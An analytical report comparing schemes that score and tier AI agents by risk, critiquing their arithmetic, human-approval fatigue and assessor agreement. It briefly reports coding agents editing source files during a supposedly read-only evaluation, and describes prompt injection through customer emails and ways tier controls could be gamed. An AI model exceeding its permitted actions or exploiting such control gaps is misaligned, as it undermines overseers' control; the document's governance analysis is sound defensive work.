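According to *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, each of the four factors is scored from 1 to 4 and the scores are multiplied. A product of 1 to 6 is low, 7 to 24 is medium and 25 to 256 is high. The Cloud Security Alliance's paper does not give these bands. Its text describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table has only 1, 2 and 3. In its high-risk example, an agent that can change access rules on live systems gets grades of 3, 2, 3 and 3. The product of these grades is 54, but the paper gives a total of 48. The same total appears in the Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the paper. Four whole numbers from 1 to 3 cannot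 multiply to 48, so the total may come from a draft that used a longer scale.

If the bands stay the same, the choice of scale greatly changes the share of grade combinations that count as high. With grades from 1 to 3, 15 of the 81 possible combinations are high (19%). With grades from 1 to 4, 120 of 256 are high (47%), 105 are medium and 31 are low. With grades from 1 to 5, 70% are high. An organisation that follows the paper's text could therefore sort the same agents very differently from one that follows its table.

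On the four-point scale, the refund agent might score 2 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 2 for impact. The product is 36, which is high risk. Yet the Alliance's description of medium risk includes a customer-support bot that issues refunds by preset rules, because the company might lose money but could fix the problem. The permission score could explain the difference. The Alliance gives a middle score for "targeted write operations" and a high one for writing to production systems, and paying refunds fits both descriptions. With a 2 for permission, the product is 24, which is medium risk. Lowering any one of the four scores by a point would also make this agent medium risk.

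The Alliance presents this sensitivity as a benefit, because teams have a reason to make small improvements in safeguards if these can greatly reduce the score. For example, requiring approval for larger refunds might lower the autonomy grade from 3 to 2 and cut the score by a third. The formula provides no evidence about whether losses would also fall by a third.

Multiplication makes sense for quantities such as probabilities and dollars. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500. But grades are ranks. A 4 for permission means more access than a 2, and nobody has established that it means twice the danger. Changing how the ranks are numbered can even change which of two agents looks riskier. Suppose one agent scores 2 on all four factors and another scores 4, 3, 1 and 1. Their products are 16 and 12, so the first looks riskier. If the four ranks were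 numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, they would stay in the same order, but the products would be 16 and 32, and the second agent would look riskier. Risk matrices in other fields have drawn similar criticism.

Multiplying the grades can also hide a high one, although less consistently than averaging does. An agent with a 4 for permission and 1s elsewhere scores 4 and is rated low risk. If a second factor rises to 4, the score is 16, the same as for the agent with four 2s. The Alliance tells assessors to keep the separate grades alongside the score because two systems with the same score can have very different weaknesses.

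*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* also points out that multiplying factors assumes they are independent. The Alliance's factors overlap because it defines impact as the greatest plausible harm "given the permissions and autonomy you granted". An agent with wide permissions is therefore likely to get a higher impact grade too, so the formula counts the permissions twice.

### A blend of impact, autonomy and tools

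Narayanan and Nagaraj combine three inputs:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact score, from 1 to 10, for the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the tool score, which adds up a weight for each tool the agent can use, to a maximum of 20:

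| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as transfers of money | 5.0 |

The highest possible R is 38. Narayanan and Nagaraj put the cut-offs at 40% and 75% of that figure, so the middle tier starts at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

The refund agent reads three internal sources and can make irreversible payments, so T is 3 × 0.5 + 5 = 6.5. Its autonomy is 4, because staff see exceptions but do not review routine refunds. Impact is harder to judge because Narayanan and Nagaraj describe only three points on that scale: 1 for looking up information, 5 for recommendations to a person who makes consequential decisions, and 10 for direct, unconfirmed access to a trading or credit system. The agent's ability to make payments puts it somewhere between 5 and 10, but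 perhaps it belongs below 5 because the sums are small. Two careful assessors could easily differ by one point, which can be enough to change the tier. With an impact of 5, R is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 14.6, which puts the agent in the lowest tier. With an impact of 6, R is 17.0 and the agent is in the middle tier.

The formula is meant to stop agents from reaching a high tier just by having many tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an indexing agent with 60 tools that only read internal data. Adding its uncapped tool score of 30 to its impact-autonomy product of 2 would give 32, among the highest scores in their inventory. The blended formula gives it 9.2, which keeps it in the lowest tier. Most of this reduction comes from the low weight on tools. The cap is not essential here, since the agent would score 13.2 without it.

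Adding tools can lift an agent into a higher tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they have proved that the number of tools alone never can. Their proof shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which is less than the 15.2 needed for the middle tier. An agent that already has points from impact and autonomy may need just a few more. Three extra tools for reading internal data would raise the refund agent's T to 8 and its score to exactly 15.2, the start of the middle tier. In their simulated inventory of 17 agents, seven of the ten agents above the lowest tier would drop by a tier if their tool scores were zero. Those scores reflect how dangerous the tools are as well as how many there are, so the seven may well deserve their tiers.

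Impact and autonomy also influence the score more than the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 suggest, because their product can reach 50 and the tool score can reach only 20. After weighting, impact and autonomy account for 30 of the 38 available points, or 79%.

The low weight on tools is a problem when an agent has few but powerful tools and a person approves its actions. An agent with four tools for trading or wiring money, an impact of 10, an autonomy grade of 1 and a tool score of 20 would have an R of 14.0. That would put it in the lowest tier, with the lightest checks. No agent with an autonomy grade of 1 can score above 14.0, so the formula relies on the approvals being real.

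That example also shows that the inputs overlap. The description of impact 10 includes the condition that no person confirms the action, so multiplying impact by autonomy counts autonomy twice. Assessors who followed the description strictly would never combine an impact of 10 with an autonomy of 1, but they could still combine a 9 with a 1, which would give an even lower score.

Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate a second figure for agents that depend on other agents. They add 15 points to R for each upstream agent that has failed its tests and 5 for each one that is blocked. If the refund agent got its order data from a failed agent, its figure would rise from 14.6 to 29.6. This shows reviewers how badly the failure affects the agent, but it doesn't change the agent's tier or the decision to block it.

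### One agent, three different tiers

| Rule | Refund agent's result | Tier | A small change that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | High | Reduce both 3s to 2: medium |
| Average (Satta Chiris and Mishra) | 37.5 of 100 | Medium | Reduce two grades by one step each: low |
| Product (Cloud Security Alliance) | 36 of 256 | High | Reduce any factor by one: medium |
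| Blend (Narayanan and Nagaraj) | 14.6 of 38 | Lowest | Raise impact from 5 to 6: middle |

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions, so changing the formula would not remove it. Liu and colleagues give a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, whether the agent can pay $50 or $5 million. The grade for blast radius may capture some of the difference, but it cannot offset the 3. In the blend, the size of the possible loss directly affects the impact score, so an agent that makes only small payments can end up in the lowest tier.

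The result would change which checks the agent gets. Liu and colleagues' top tier requires outside validation, while in Narayanan and Nagaraj's lowest tier the agent would not be tested for prompt injection. That is a serious omission, because strangers write the emails this agent reads and it can send them money. A bank that used the blend would be wise to require those tests for any agent that reads outsiders' messages and can pay them, whatever its score.

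### Scoring a flaw instead of an agent

A fifth formula is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The system scores individual vulnerabilities in an agent, so an agent with no known vulnerability has no score. It is therefore unsuitable for tiering agents before deployment, but useful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

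The calculation starts from the flaw's rating in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale that security teams already use for ordinary software. An assessor then grades the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors that could make the flaw worse, including autonomy, tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. The total of the ten grades determines how much of the gap between the CVSS rating and 10 the formula fills:

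uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores are medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

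Suppose the refund agent has a flaw with a CVSS rating of 6.0, a demonstrated exploit and no safeguards. If the ten factors add up to 4, the uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.55, which raises the score to 7.6 and moves the flaw from medium to high. Strong safeguards would bring the score down to 5.1.

The mitigation factor lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7 when safeguards are strong, so no flaw with strong safeguards can be rated high or critical. This is odd, because OWASP justifies the factor's lower limit by saying that no safeguard can fully remove the risk. The rating depends heavily on whether assessors stick to OWASP's definition of strong safeguards, which requires that someone has validated them and that they work consistently in real conditions.

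OWASP warns users that the scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average the scores of several flaws, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. The warning is sound, but it also applies to the formula, which adds up ten ordinal grades as if each half-point of autonomy, memory or self-modification were worth the same. It applies to the average in *AURA* too.

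### Where the weights and cut-offs come from

Nobody fitted the weights or cut-offs in any of these five schemes to incident records. Liu and colleagues in effect treat all twelve dimensions as equally important, because a 3 on any of them has the same consequence. Satta Chiris and Mishra compared eleven frameworks and chose core dimensions that recur in them, such as accountability, which appears in all eleven. This recurrence measures how much the frameworks' writers agree. Accountability may matter a great deal for governance without helping to predict which action will go wrong.

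Narayanan and Nagaraj simply set the weight of 0.6, and they describe the cap of 20 on tools as a design choice that a real organisation would calibrate against its own operational data. Their simulation can confirm that the arithmetic and the blocking rule work as intended, but its agents are invented, so there are no real failures to check the tiers against. OWASP took its cut-offs from CVSS so that users could combine the two systems, even though OWASP scores include an uplift that CVSS ratings lack. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well safeguards work.

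The closest to an exception is *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for AI systems in general. *CORTEX* analyses more than 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and sorts the failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. It estimates a vulnerability's likelihood from how often its group appears in the database and multiplies that by impact. It then applies a curve that gives extra weight to severe risks and adjusts the result for factors such as the setting, applicable regulation and safeguards. Finally, it recalculates the score many times with randomly varied inputs to show how much the score might change. None of the four schemes for tiering agents includes this last step, which would have shown that the refund agent's tier is unstable.

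Counts of reported incidents are still a poor substitute for likelihood. If a database contains 100 chatbot failures and 10 trading system failures, chatbots may be less reliable, or there may be far more of them. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many systems of each kind ran without trouble, which a database of failures does not include. Journalists are also more likely to report some failures than others. Muhammad and colleagues can therefore show which kinds of failure dominate the public record, but an organisation cannot tell from that record how likely its own agent is to fail.

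Fitting a score properly would require the pre-deployment grades of many agents and a record of what happened to each one afterwards, including those that caused no trouble. Analysts could then estimate how much each dimension adds to the chance or cost of an incident, while adjusting for the stricter controls on agents in higher tiers. A common statistical rule of thumb is to have about ten incidents per estimated weight, or 120 for a scheme with twelve dimensions. Most organisations would have to pool their records with others or count near misses to reach that number.

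Setting a cut-off also requires knowing what the controls cost. Suppose outside validation costs $10,000 and would halve an agent's expected losses. It is worth paying for if those losses exceed $20,000. A fitted score could be converted into expected losses, so the cut-off would be the score that corresponds to $20,000. The cut-offs of 15.2 on the blend and 60 in *AURA* don't correspond to any particular loss, so we can't tell whether they are too strict or too lenient.

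Until such data exist, the separate grades are more useful than the total. An organisation that keeps them can recalculate old scores when better weights become available and check whether the agents that failed had anything in common. If it kept only the refund agent's total of 36, it could not tell whether the agent had wide permissions and a modest impact or the reverse.

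## How does a tier decide what an agent may do alone?

An organisation can use tiers to set an agent's permissions in two ways. It can score the agent before launch and set controls to match its tier, so that the agent's freedom changes only when someone scores it again. Or it can give every agent very little freedom at first and extend it as the agent builds a record of good work.

Most pre-deployment schemes follow the fixed design. For example, *ACGP-1005*, part of a little-known protocol for governing agents, maps a score from 0 to 15 onto six tiers, each with its own required controls. A chatbot that answers common questions belongs in the lowest tier, a customer-support agent in the third and an autonomous trader in the fifth. Under a fixed design, a trading agent that works faultlessly for a year stays in its tier, because the tier depends on what the agent could do, not on how well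 it has performed.

The earned design is meant to account for how often an agent makes errors. A long enough record of past work, judged attentively, could distinguish the two earlier refund agents, which received the same grade despite error rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

### The Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published in February, names its four levels after human jobs:

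- **Intern.** The agent reads data and reports on it. It cannot change records or send messages.
- **Junior.** The agent recommends actions and drafts documents, and carries out an action only after a person approves it.
- **Senior.** The agent acts alone within set limits and tells people afterwards. The Alliance's examples include customer refunds.
- **Principal.** The agent runs an approved area of work by itself and passes only unusual cases to people. It can also ask for extra permissions for a limited time.

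An agent moves up a level by passing five gates, all of which get harder as it rises:

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance:** minimum time at the lower level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| **Performance:** accuracy | No threshold | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| **Performance:** availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
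| **Security validation** | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also penetration testing | Also adversarial testing |
| **Business value** | Success metrics, a baseline and stakeholders' agreement | Also a calculation of return on investment | Same as for Senior |
| **Incident record** | No critical incidents | Also causes analysed and fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
| **Governance sign-off** | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

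An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to reach the top level. The order of the security checks is questionable, because a Senior agent can already pay refunds without approval, while adversarial testing, which would normally include prompt injection, becomes compulsory only for Principal. A penetration test might cover the same attacks, but the Alliance does not require it to.

Demotion is meant to be much faster than promotion. Josh Woodruff, whose company MassiveScale.AI offers paid help with the framework, writes that any significant incident triggers demotion automatically. In *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, Woodruff (2026) adds that an organisation can revoke an agent's autonomy in seconds. RuleMesh, which sells compliance software, gives a fuller but second-hand account of the specification in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does*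 (2026). By that account, a critical incident at any level returns the agent to Intern, three minor incidents in one evaluation period cause it to drop a level, and a change of the underlying language model resets its trust entirely. Whether an agent is demoted, and how far, then depends heavily on who classifies the incidents, since a team that relies on an agent has a reason to call a failure minor.

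The Cloud Security Alliance offers one case as evidence. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many permissions, an unnamed healthcare IT team introduced its next agent as an Intern. Two weeks later it promoted the agent to Junior, where people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changing them. The Alliance doesn't say how many recommendations the agent made, and its account ends before the agent did anything unsupervised. The case is evidence that a team can follow the procedure, but it doesn't cover the next promotion, which is the risky one.

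Woodruff also notes that two other organisations built software to the specification within 30 days of publication. Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released for peer review in June 2026, builds the framework into the Alliance's wider guidance on governing agents. This uptake suggests that engineers find the design clear, but it doesn't show whether promoted agents cause fewer incidents than agents that went live with full permissions.

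### AWS's graduated autonomy

The Alliance's levels change over weeks, after meetings and signatures. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from August 2026, describes software that recalculates an agent's standing as it works. The software grades the agent's last 50 actions from 0 to 100 on five measures and combines them:

trust score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

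Accuracy is how often finished tasks match the expected outcome. Safety is whether the agent stays within its boundaries and uses only permitted tools, and consistency is how predictably it uses those tools. Compliance is whether it gives its reasoning before acting and obeys its guardrails, and efficiency is whether it avoids needless retries.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
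|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify; people review flagged anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything; people audit afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, its score must stay at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its current tier. The 5-point gap prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth.

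An agent also drops at once if its safety measure falls below a separate floor. The floor is needed because an agent with a safety grade of 0 and perfect grades on everything else would still score 80, which is high enough for promotion into the "Trusted" band. An agent with perfect safety and an efficiency grade of 0 would score 85, so breaking every boundary lowers the average only 5 points more than wasting resources does. Averages have the same weakness in pre-deployment scoring, where a critical-dimension rule fixes it in the same way.

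AWS does not give a number for the floor, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose safety is the percentage of actions without a breach. One breach in 50 actions lowers it to 98 and takes 0.4 points off the total. A safety floor of 90 would tolerate five breaches in every 50 actions, which might be acceptable if the agent opened the wrong folder each time but absurd if it emailed out customer records. So some events need to cause demotion the first time they happen. AWS does this for prompt injection. If its filter finds a known attack phrase in what the agent is about to send to a tool, it blocks the call and the agent is demoted. But a stranger might be able to get a refund agent demoted on purpose, by writing an email with an attack phrase that ends up in one of its tool calls.

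A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier. It hides the tools that the tier forbids, checks each call separately, and refuses anything that no rule permits. A written instruction is a poor substitute. In March 2026, RuleMesh asked three coding agents to check a web application against 118 privacy requirements. The evaluation was supposed to be read-only, but two of the agents edited the source files.

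When agents delegate work to each other, AWS gives the action the tier of the least trusted agent in the chain. Otherwise an agent on probation, which may only read, could get money paid out by asking a T4 agent to do it. But under this rule, adding one new agent to an established process can limit the whole process to reading. The rule also covers only delegation, so it doesn't apply when a T4 agent acts on a report that a probationary agent wrote, even though a false figure in the report can cause a wrong payment.

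*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog about one of the two projects that Woodruff mentions, describes a similar scheme. Each agent has a trust score out of 1,000. It starts in a read-only sandbox and gains more freedom at 400, 700 and 900. It can delegate only permissions narrower than its own. Unlike in AWS's scheme, trust decays if the agent does nothing to renew it. Decay makes sense because old evidence may no longer apply, but it penalises an agent that does an important job once a quarter.

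### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent, its chance of completing n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

An agent with 50 clean actions could still have a failure rate of 5.8%, or about one in 17. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 clean actions, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the agent fails once along the way, the last figure rises to about 47,000.

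A window of 50 requests is too short to separate the two refund agents. The agent that wrongly pays 1 request in 100 has a 61% chance of handling 50 requests without an error, compared with 99.5% for the agent that wrongly pays 1 in 10,000. Because the window rolls forward, the worse agent can also try again after each error, and it completes its first run of 50 without an error after about 65 requests on average. Even an agent that fails one time in 20 does so after about 240 requests on average, which is less than a day's work at 10,000 requests a month.

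AWS allows an agent into T4, the tier with full access, even if some of its last 50 actions were wrong. If accuracy is the percentage of correct actions, an agent with 7 errors in those 50 actions (14%) and perfect grades otherwise would score 96.5, which is enough to enter T4. Some of those errors would probably lower its other grades too, but the weights alone would not keep it out.

The short window is much better suited to demotion. If an agent suddenly starts failing one time in five, the failures will almost certainly show up within 50 actions, whereas a window of 30,000 would hide the change for days. An organisation could use a long record for promotion and a short one for demotion.

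The Cloud Security Alliance's published gates set minimum periods in weeks but no minimum number of actions. An agent that makes five recommendations a week would make only 20 in its four weeks as a Junior, and even if all 20 were right, its error rate could still be as high as 14%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that meets the requirement of no critical incidents in eight weeks could still have a rate of up to about 19 a year. Percentage thresholds also allow a busy agent to make many errors. A refund agent could pay more than 180 refunds wrongly in eight weeks and still have an accuracy above 99%.

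An agent should need a longer record when its failures cost more. If each wrong refund loses $50, a failure rate of 1 in 100 costs an average of 50 cents per request. If each loses $5,000, the rate has to be 1 in 10,000 to keep the same average cost, and the clean record needed to show that rate grows from 300 actions to 30,000. The Alliance applies the same thresholds to every agent, and so does AWS's template, although its users can change the numbers. A risk tier assigned before launch could instead set how long a record the agent needs before each promotion.

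That approach doesn't work for agents that rarely take high-stakes actions. An agent that makes 20 payments a day would need more than four years to make 30,000. An organisation can't realistically wait long enough for a record that would justify letting such an agent act alone, so safety has to come from limits on each payment, a delay during which staff can cancel it, or a second check.

### When past work is a poor guide

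The arithmetic also assumes that future work will resemble past work. Fifty near-identical emails are weaker evidence than 50 varied ones, because an agent that handles a common request correctly will probably keep doing so, but the unusual cases remain untested. Promotion makes that assumption less reliable because it is meant to give the agent new work.

An Intern only reads and reports, so its record can reveal that it misreads the refund policy, but not what happens when it uses a payment tool. For example, the payment system might time out after the money has been sent, and the agent might try again and pay twice. The Junior level narrows this gap because reviewers see the actions the agent would take, and the approved ones run. But a reviewer still checks each action and might stop the second payment. The agent doesn't face the problem alone until it is promoted to Senior.

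A change of language model also weakens the record, because the new model did not produce it. By RuleMesh's account, the Alliance's specification requires a full reset when the model changes. If the vendor replaced the model every six months and the rule were followed strictly, an agent would spend at least 14 of every 26 weeks working its way back to Principal. Organisations would be tempted to keep an old model, or to decide that an update was too small to count as a change of model.

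AWS tests each change instead. When developers alter the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, the new version must pass test cases with known answers, including attempts at prompt injection and data theft. One unauthorised tool call in any of the attack cases blocks the release. This takes less work than starting again and gives every agent adversarial testing, whatever its tier. However, a vendor's update can change the model's behaviour without triggering the tests, because the agent's own files stay the same.

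Attackers are the group least likely to resemble past traffic, because ordinary messages don't work for them. An organisation whose agent has served 30,000 honest customers has learned very little about how it will handle the first one who hides instructions in an email. Promotion can also raise the rate of attack, since an agent with wide permissions is a more rewarding target than one on probation. Tests help, but they can't rule out every attack. Woodruff reports research by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, then awaiting publication, which proves that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A permission limit still holds when a hostile prompt gets through, so an agent that can pay at most $50 cannot pay $5,000 even if an email persuades it to try.

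### Human approval as a control

Both designs rely on human approval. Fixed schemes often require it at high tiers, and earned schemes require it at the levels where an agent has not yet proved itself. The people approving can develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests at the time, and the share later rose to 97%.

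Because most of those requests are probably harmless, the approval rate alone cannot show how much reviewers miss. To measure that, Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

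Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. As they tired of the requests, their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated classifier, a separate model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

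Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in Claude Code, which is a reason for some caution. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and an engineer working on a live database might review actions more carefully. But engineers would have to be several times more careful to justify the weight that risk scores give to approval. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, for instance, approval of every action can by itself keep an agent with the maximum impact score in the lowest tier.

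Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

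When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Users often reject a plan just because it isn't what they wanted, so the gap doesn't measure danger avoided. But it suggests that people read a proposal when it is infrequent and when they can see what depends on it. A shop that asked its staff to approve only refunds above $50 would probably get more careful reviews than one that asked them to approve every refund.

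### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) produced the earlier finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. It drew on interactive Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, so they had Claude classify them.

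Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from checking each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

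The conclusion is plausible for some users, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others came from users who already had what they needed. The researchers note that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions. The study also compares newer users with experienced ones, and people who disliked handing over control may have left before their 750th session.

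Supervision also requires time to intervene. A coding task may run for many minutes, and the programmer can inspect or undo the result before anyone uses it. A refund takes one call to a payment tool, so by the time a Senior agent notifies staff that it has paid someone, the money has left. Staff who watch the agent can stop a wrong refund only if the shop builds in a delay.

In the wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The first figure is an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when they did not. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering. Even so, the drop casts doubt on any scheme that assumes people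 will look hardest at the most difficult work.

### Approval as a test for promotion

Reviewer fatigue also distorts promotion decisions when approvals count towards them, because tired reviewers accept more mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's description of the Junior level requires more than 95% of recommendations to be accepted, while its table of gates requires more than 95% accuracy. The two measures are equivalent only if reviewers catch every mistake.

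Suppose a Junior agent makes 500 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If reviewers catch all 50, they accept 90% of the recommendations and the agent stays a Junior. If they catch only 13.6% of the wrong ones, as the testers did with dangerous commands, they reject about seven and accept 98.6%, and the agent becomes a Senior that acts without approval. At that detection rate, an agent could be wrong more than a third of the time and still be promoted. These figures are illustrative, since ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than dangerous commands. But less careful review still raises the acceptance rate, so the agent is allowed to act without approval sooner.

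AWS's system has a milder form of the problem. The rate at which operators reject an agent's proposals caps its safety grade. A 30% rejection rate limits safety to 70 and the total score to 94, which is too low to enter T4. If inattentive operators rejected only 3% of the same agent's proposals, the total could reach 99.4. But the system also measures accuracy against expected outcomes, and it inserts invented cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic to check which tools the agent uses.

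That idea could also work for the Alliance's gate. Before promoting an agent, an organisation could ask someone who has not seen the original decisions to recheck a random sample of the agent's recommendations and count the errors. For the refund agent, finding no errors in 300 recommendations would rule out a failure rate above 1%. Rechecking them would take ten hours at two minutes each.

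## Would two assessors put the same agent in the same tier?

The more a risk score depends on who did the scoring, the less well it can predict incidents. Suppose two assessors score the same 100 agents and their scores correlate at 0.5. If each assessor's errors are random, half of the variation in either set of scores is error. One assessor's scores then can't correlate with later incidents at more than √0.5, or about 0.71, even if an error-free score would predict incidents perfectly. If the assessors' scores correlate at only 0.2, the maximum falls to 0.45.

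Assessors can agree on a tier that doesn't predict incidents, because they can share a mistake. Two assessors using the same checklist will both overlook prompt injection if the checklist omits it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on evaluating AI agents, proposes reliability thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. It treats them as a minimum for interpreting a score, not as proof that the score measures the right thing.

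### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater reliability is how far different assessors give the same agent the same score. The simplest measure is the percentage of agents on which they agree, but this can mislead when most agents belong in one tier. Suppose assessors A and B each put 20 of 100 agents in the top tier:

| | B: top tier | B: lower tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: top tier** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
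| **A: lower tier** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 agents, which sounds good. But if each had picked 20 agents at random, they would still have agreed on about 68: 4 in the top tier (0.2 × 0.2) and 64 in the lower one (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, which *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses to compare graders of coding agents, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

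Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure reflects a practical problem, since B would give lighter checks to half of the agents that A considers most dangerous. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two assessors, and the intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numerical scores.

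Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case gets the same rating, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements pull kappa down. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored 57 interactions twice under identical settings. It gave the same risk level 88% of the time, yet kappa (in a version that gives partial credit for near misses) was only 0.16. When rating whether the advice followed policy, the judge matched its earlier answer slightly less often, 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.79. The low kappa for risk may not mean the judge was unreliable, but the 57 cases provide little evidence that it can tell high risk from low. An organisation whose agents nearly all land in the top tier would have the same problem, so it should look at both percentage agreement and kappa.

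### Evidence on scoring agents

No one appears to have published a study in which several people independently tiered the same AI agents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their framework differently and get different results. They rely on detailed rubrics to limit this, but they don't report testing how often it happens.

In the paper, the transaction agent gets a 1 for action authority although it makes payments. Under the rubric as written, it should get a 3, which would move it from medium to high risk even though its average grade would rise only from 1.25 to 1.42. One could argue that it deserves a 2, the grade for creating or changing content, because it consults people about their preferences and so has less than full authority. A 2 would keep it in the medium tier, so two assessors who both rejected the 1 could still disagree about the tier.

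The refund agent is also ambiguous because it fits two of the paper's seven types. Liu and colleagues class customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently as autonomous agents, which they rate high risk, and agents that make payments as transaction agents, which they rate medium. They tell users to score the specific system rather than assume a tier from its type, but assessors who start from the nearest worked example could start from different ratings.

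The closest thing to an agreement study uses language models as assessors and grades engineering quality rather than risk. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had panels of three language models rate 30 publicly available agents on 40 capabilities, such as whether runs have a limit and whether consequential actions are controlled. Fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. When a second panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels matched (κ = 0.79). In another comparison, the selection of files also changed, and only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is close to chance (κ = 0.09).

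The judges' individual ratings still agreed closely on what they could see. But a panel that lacked the relevant file left the capability unrated, and one unrated safety capability could keep an agent at a lower level. The results also cover a narrow range of levels. No agent could rise above level 2 because the judges saw only code and documentation, and 17 of the 18 agents with a settled level were at level 1.

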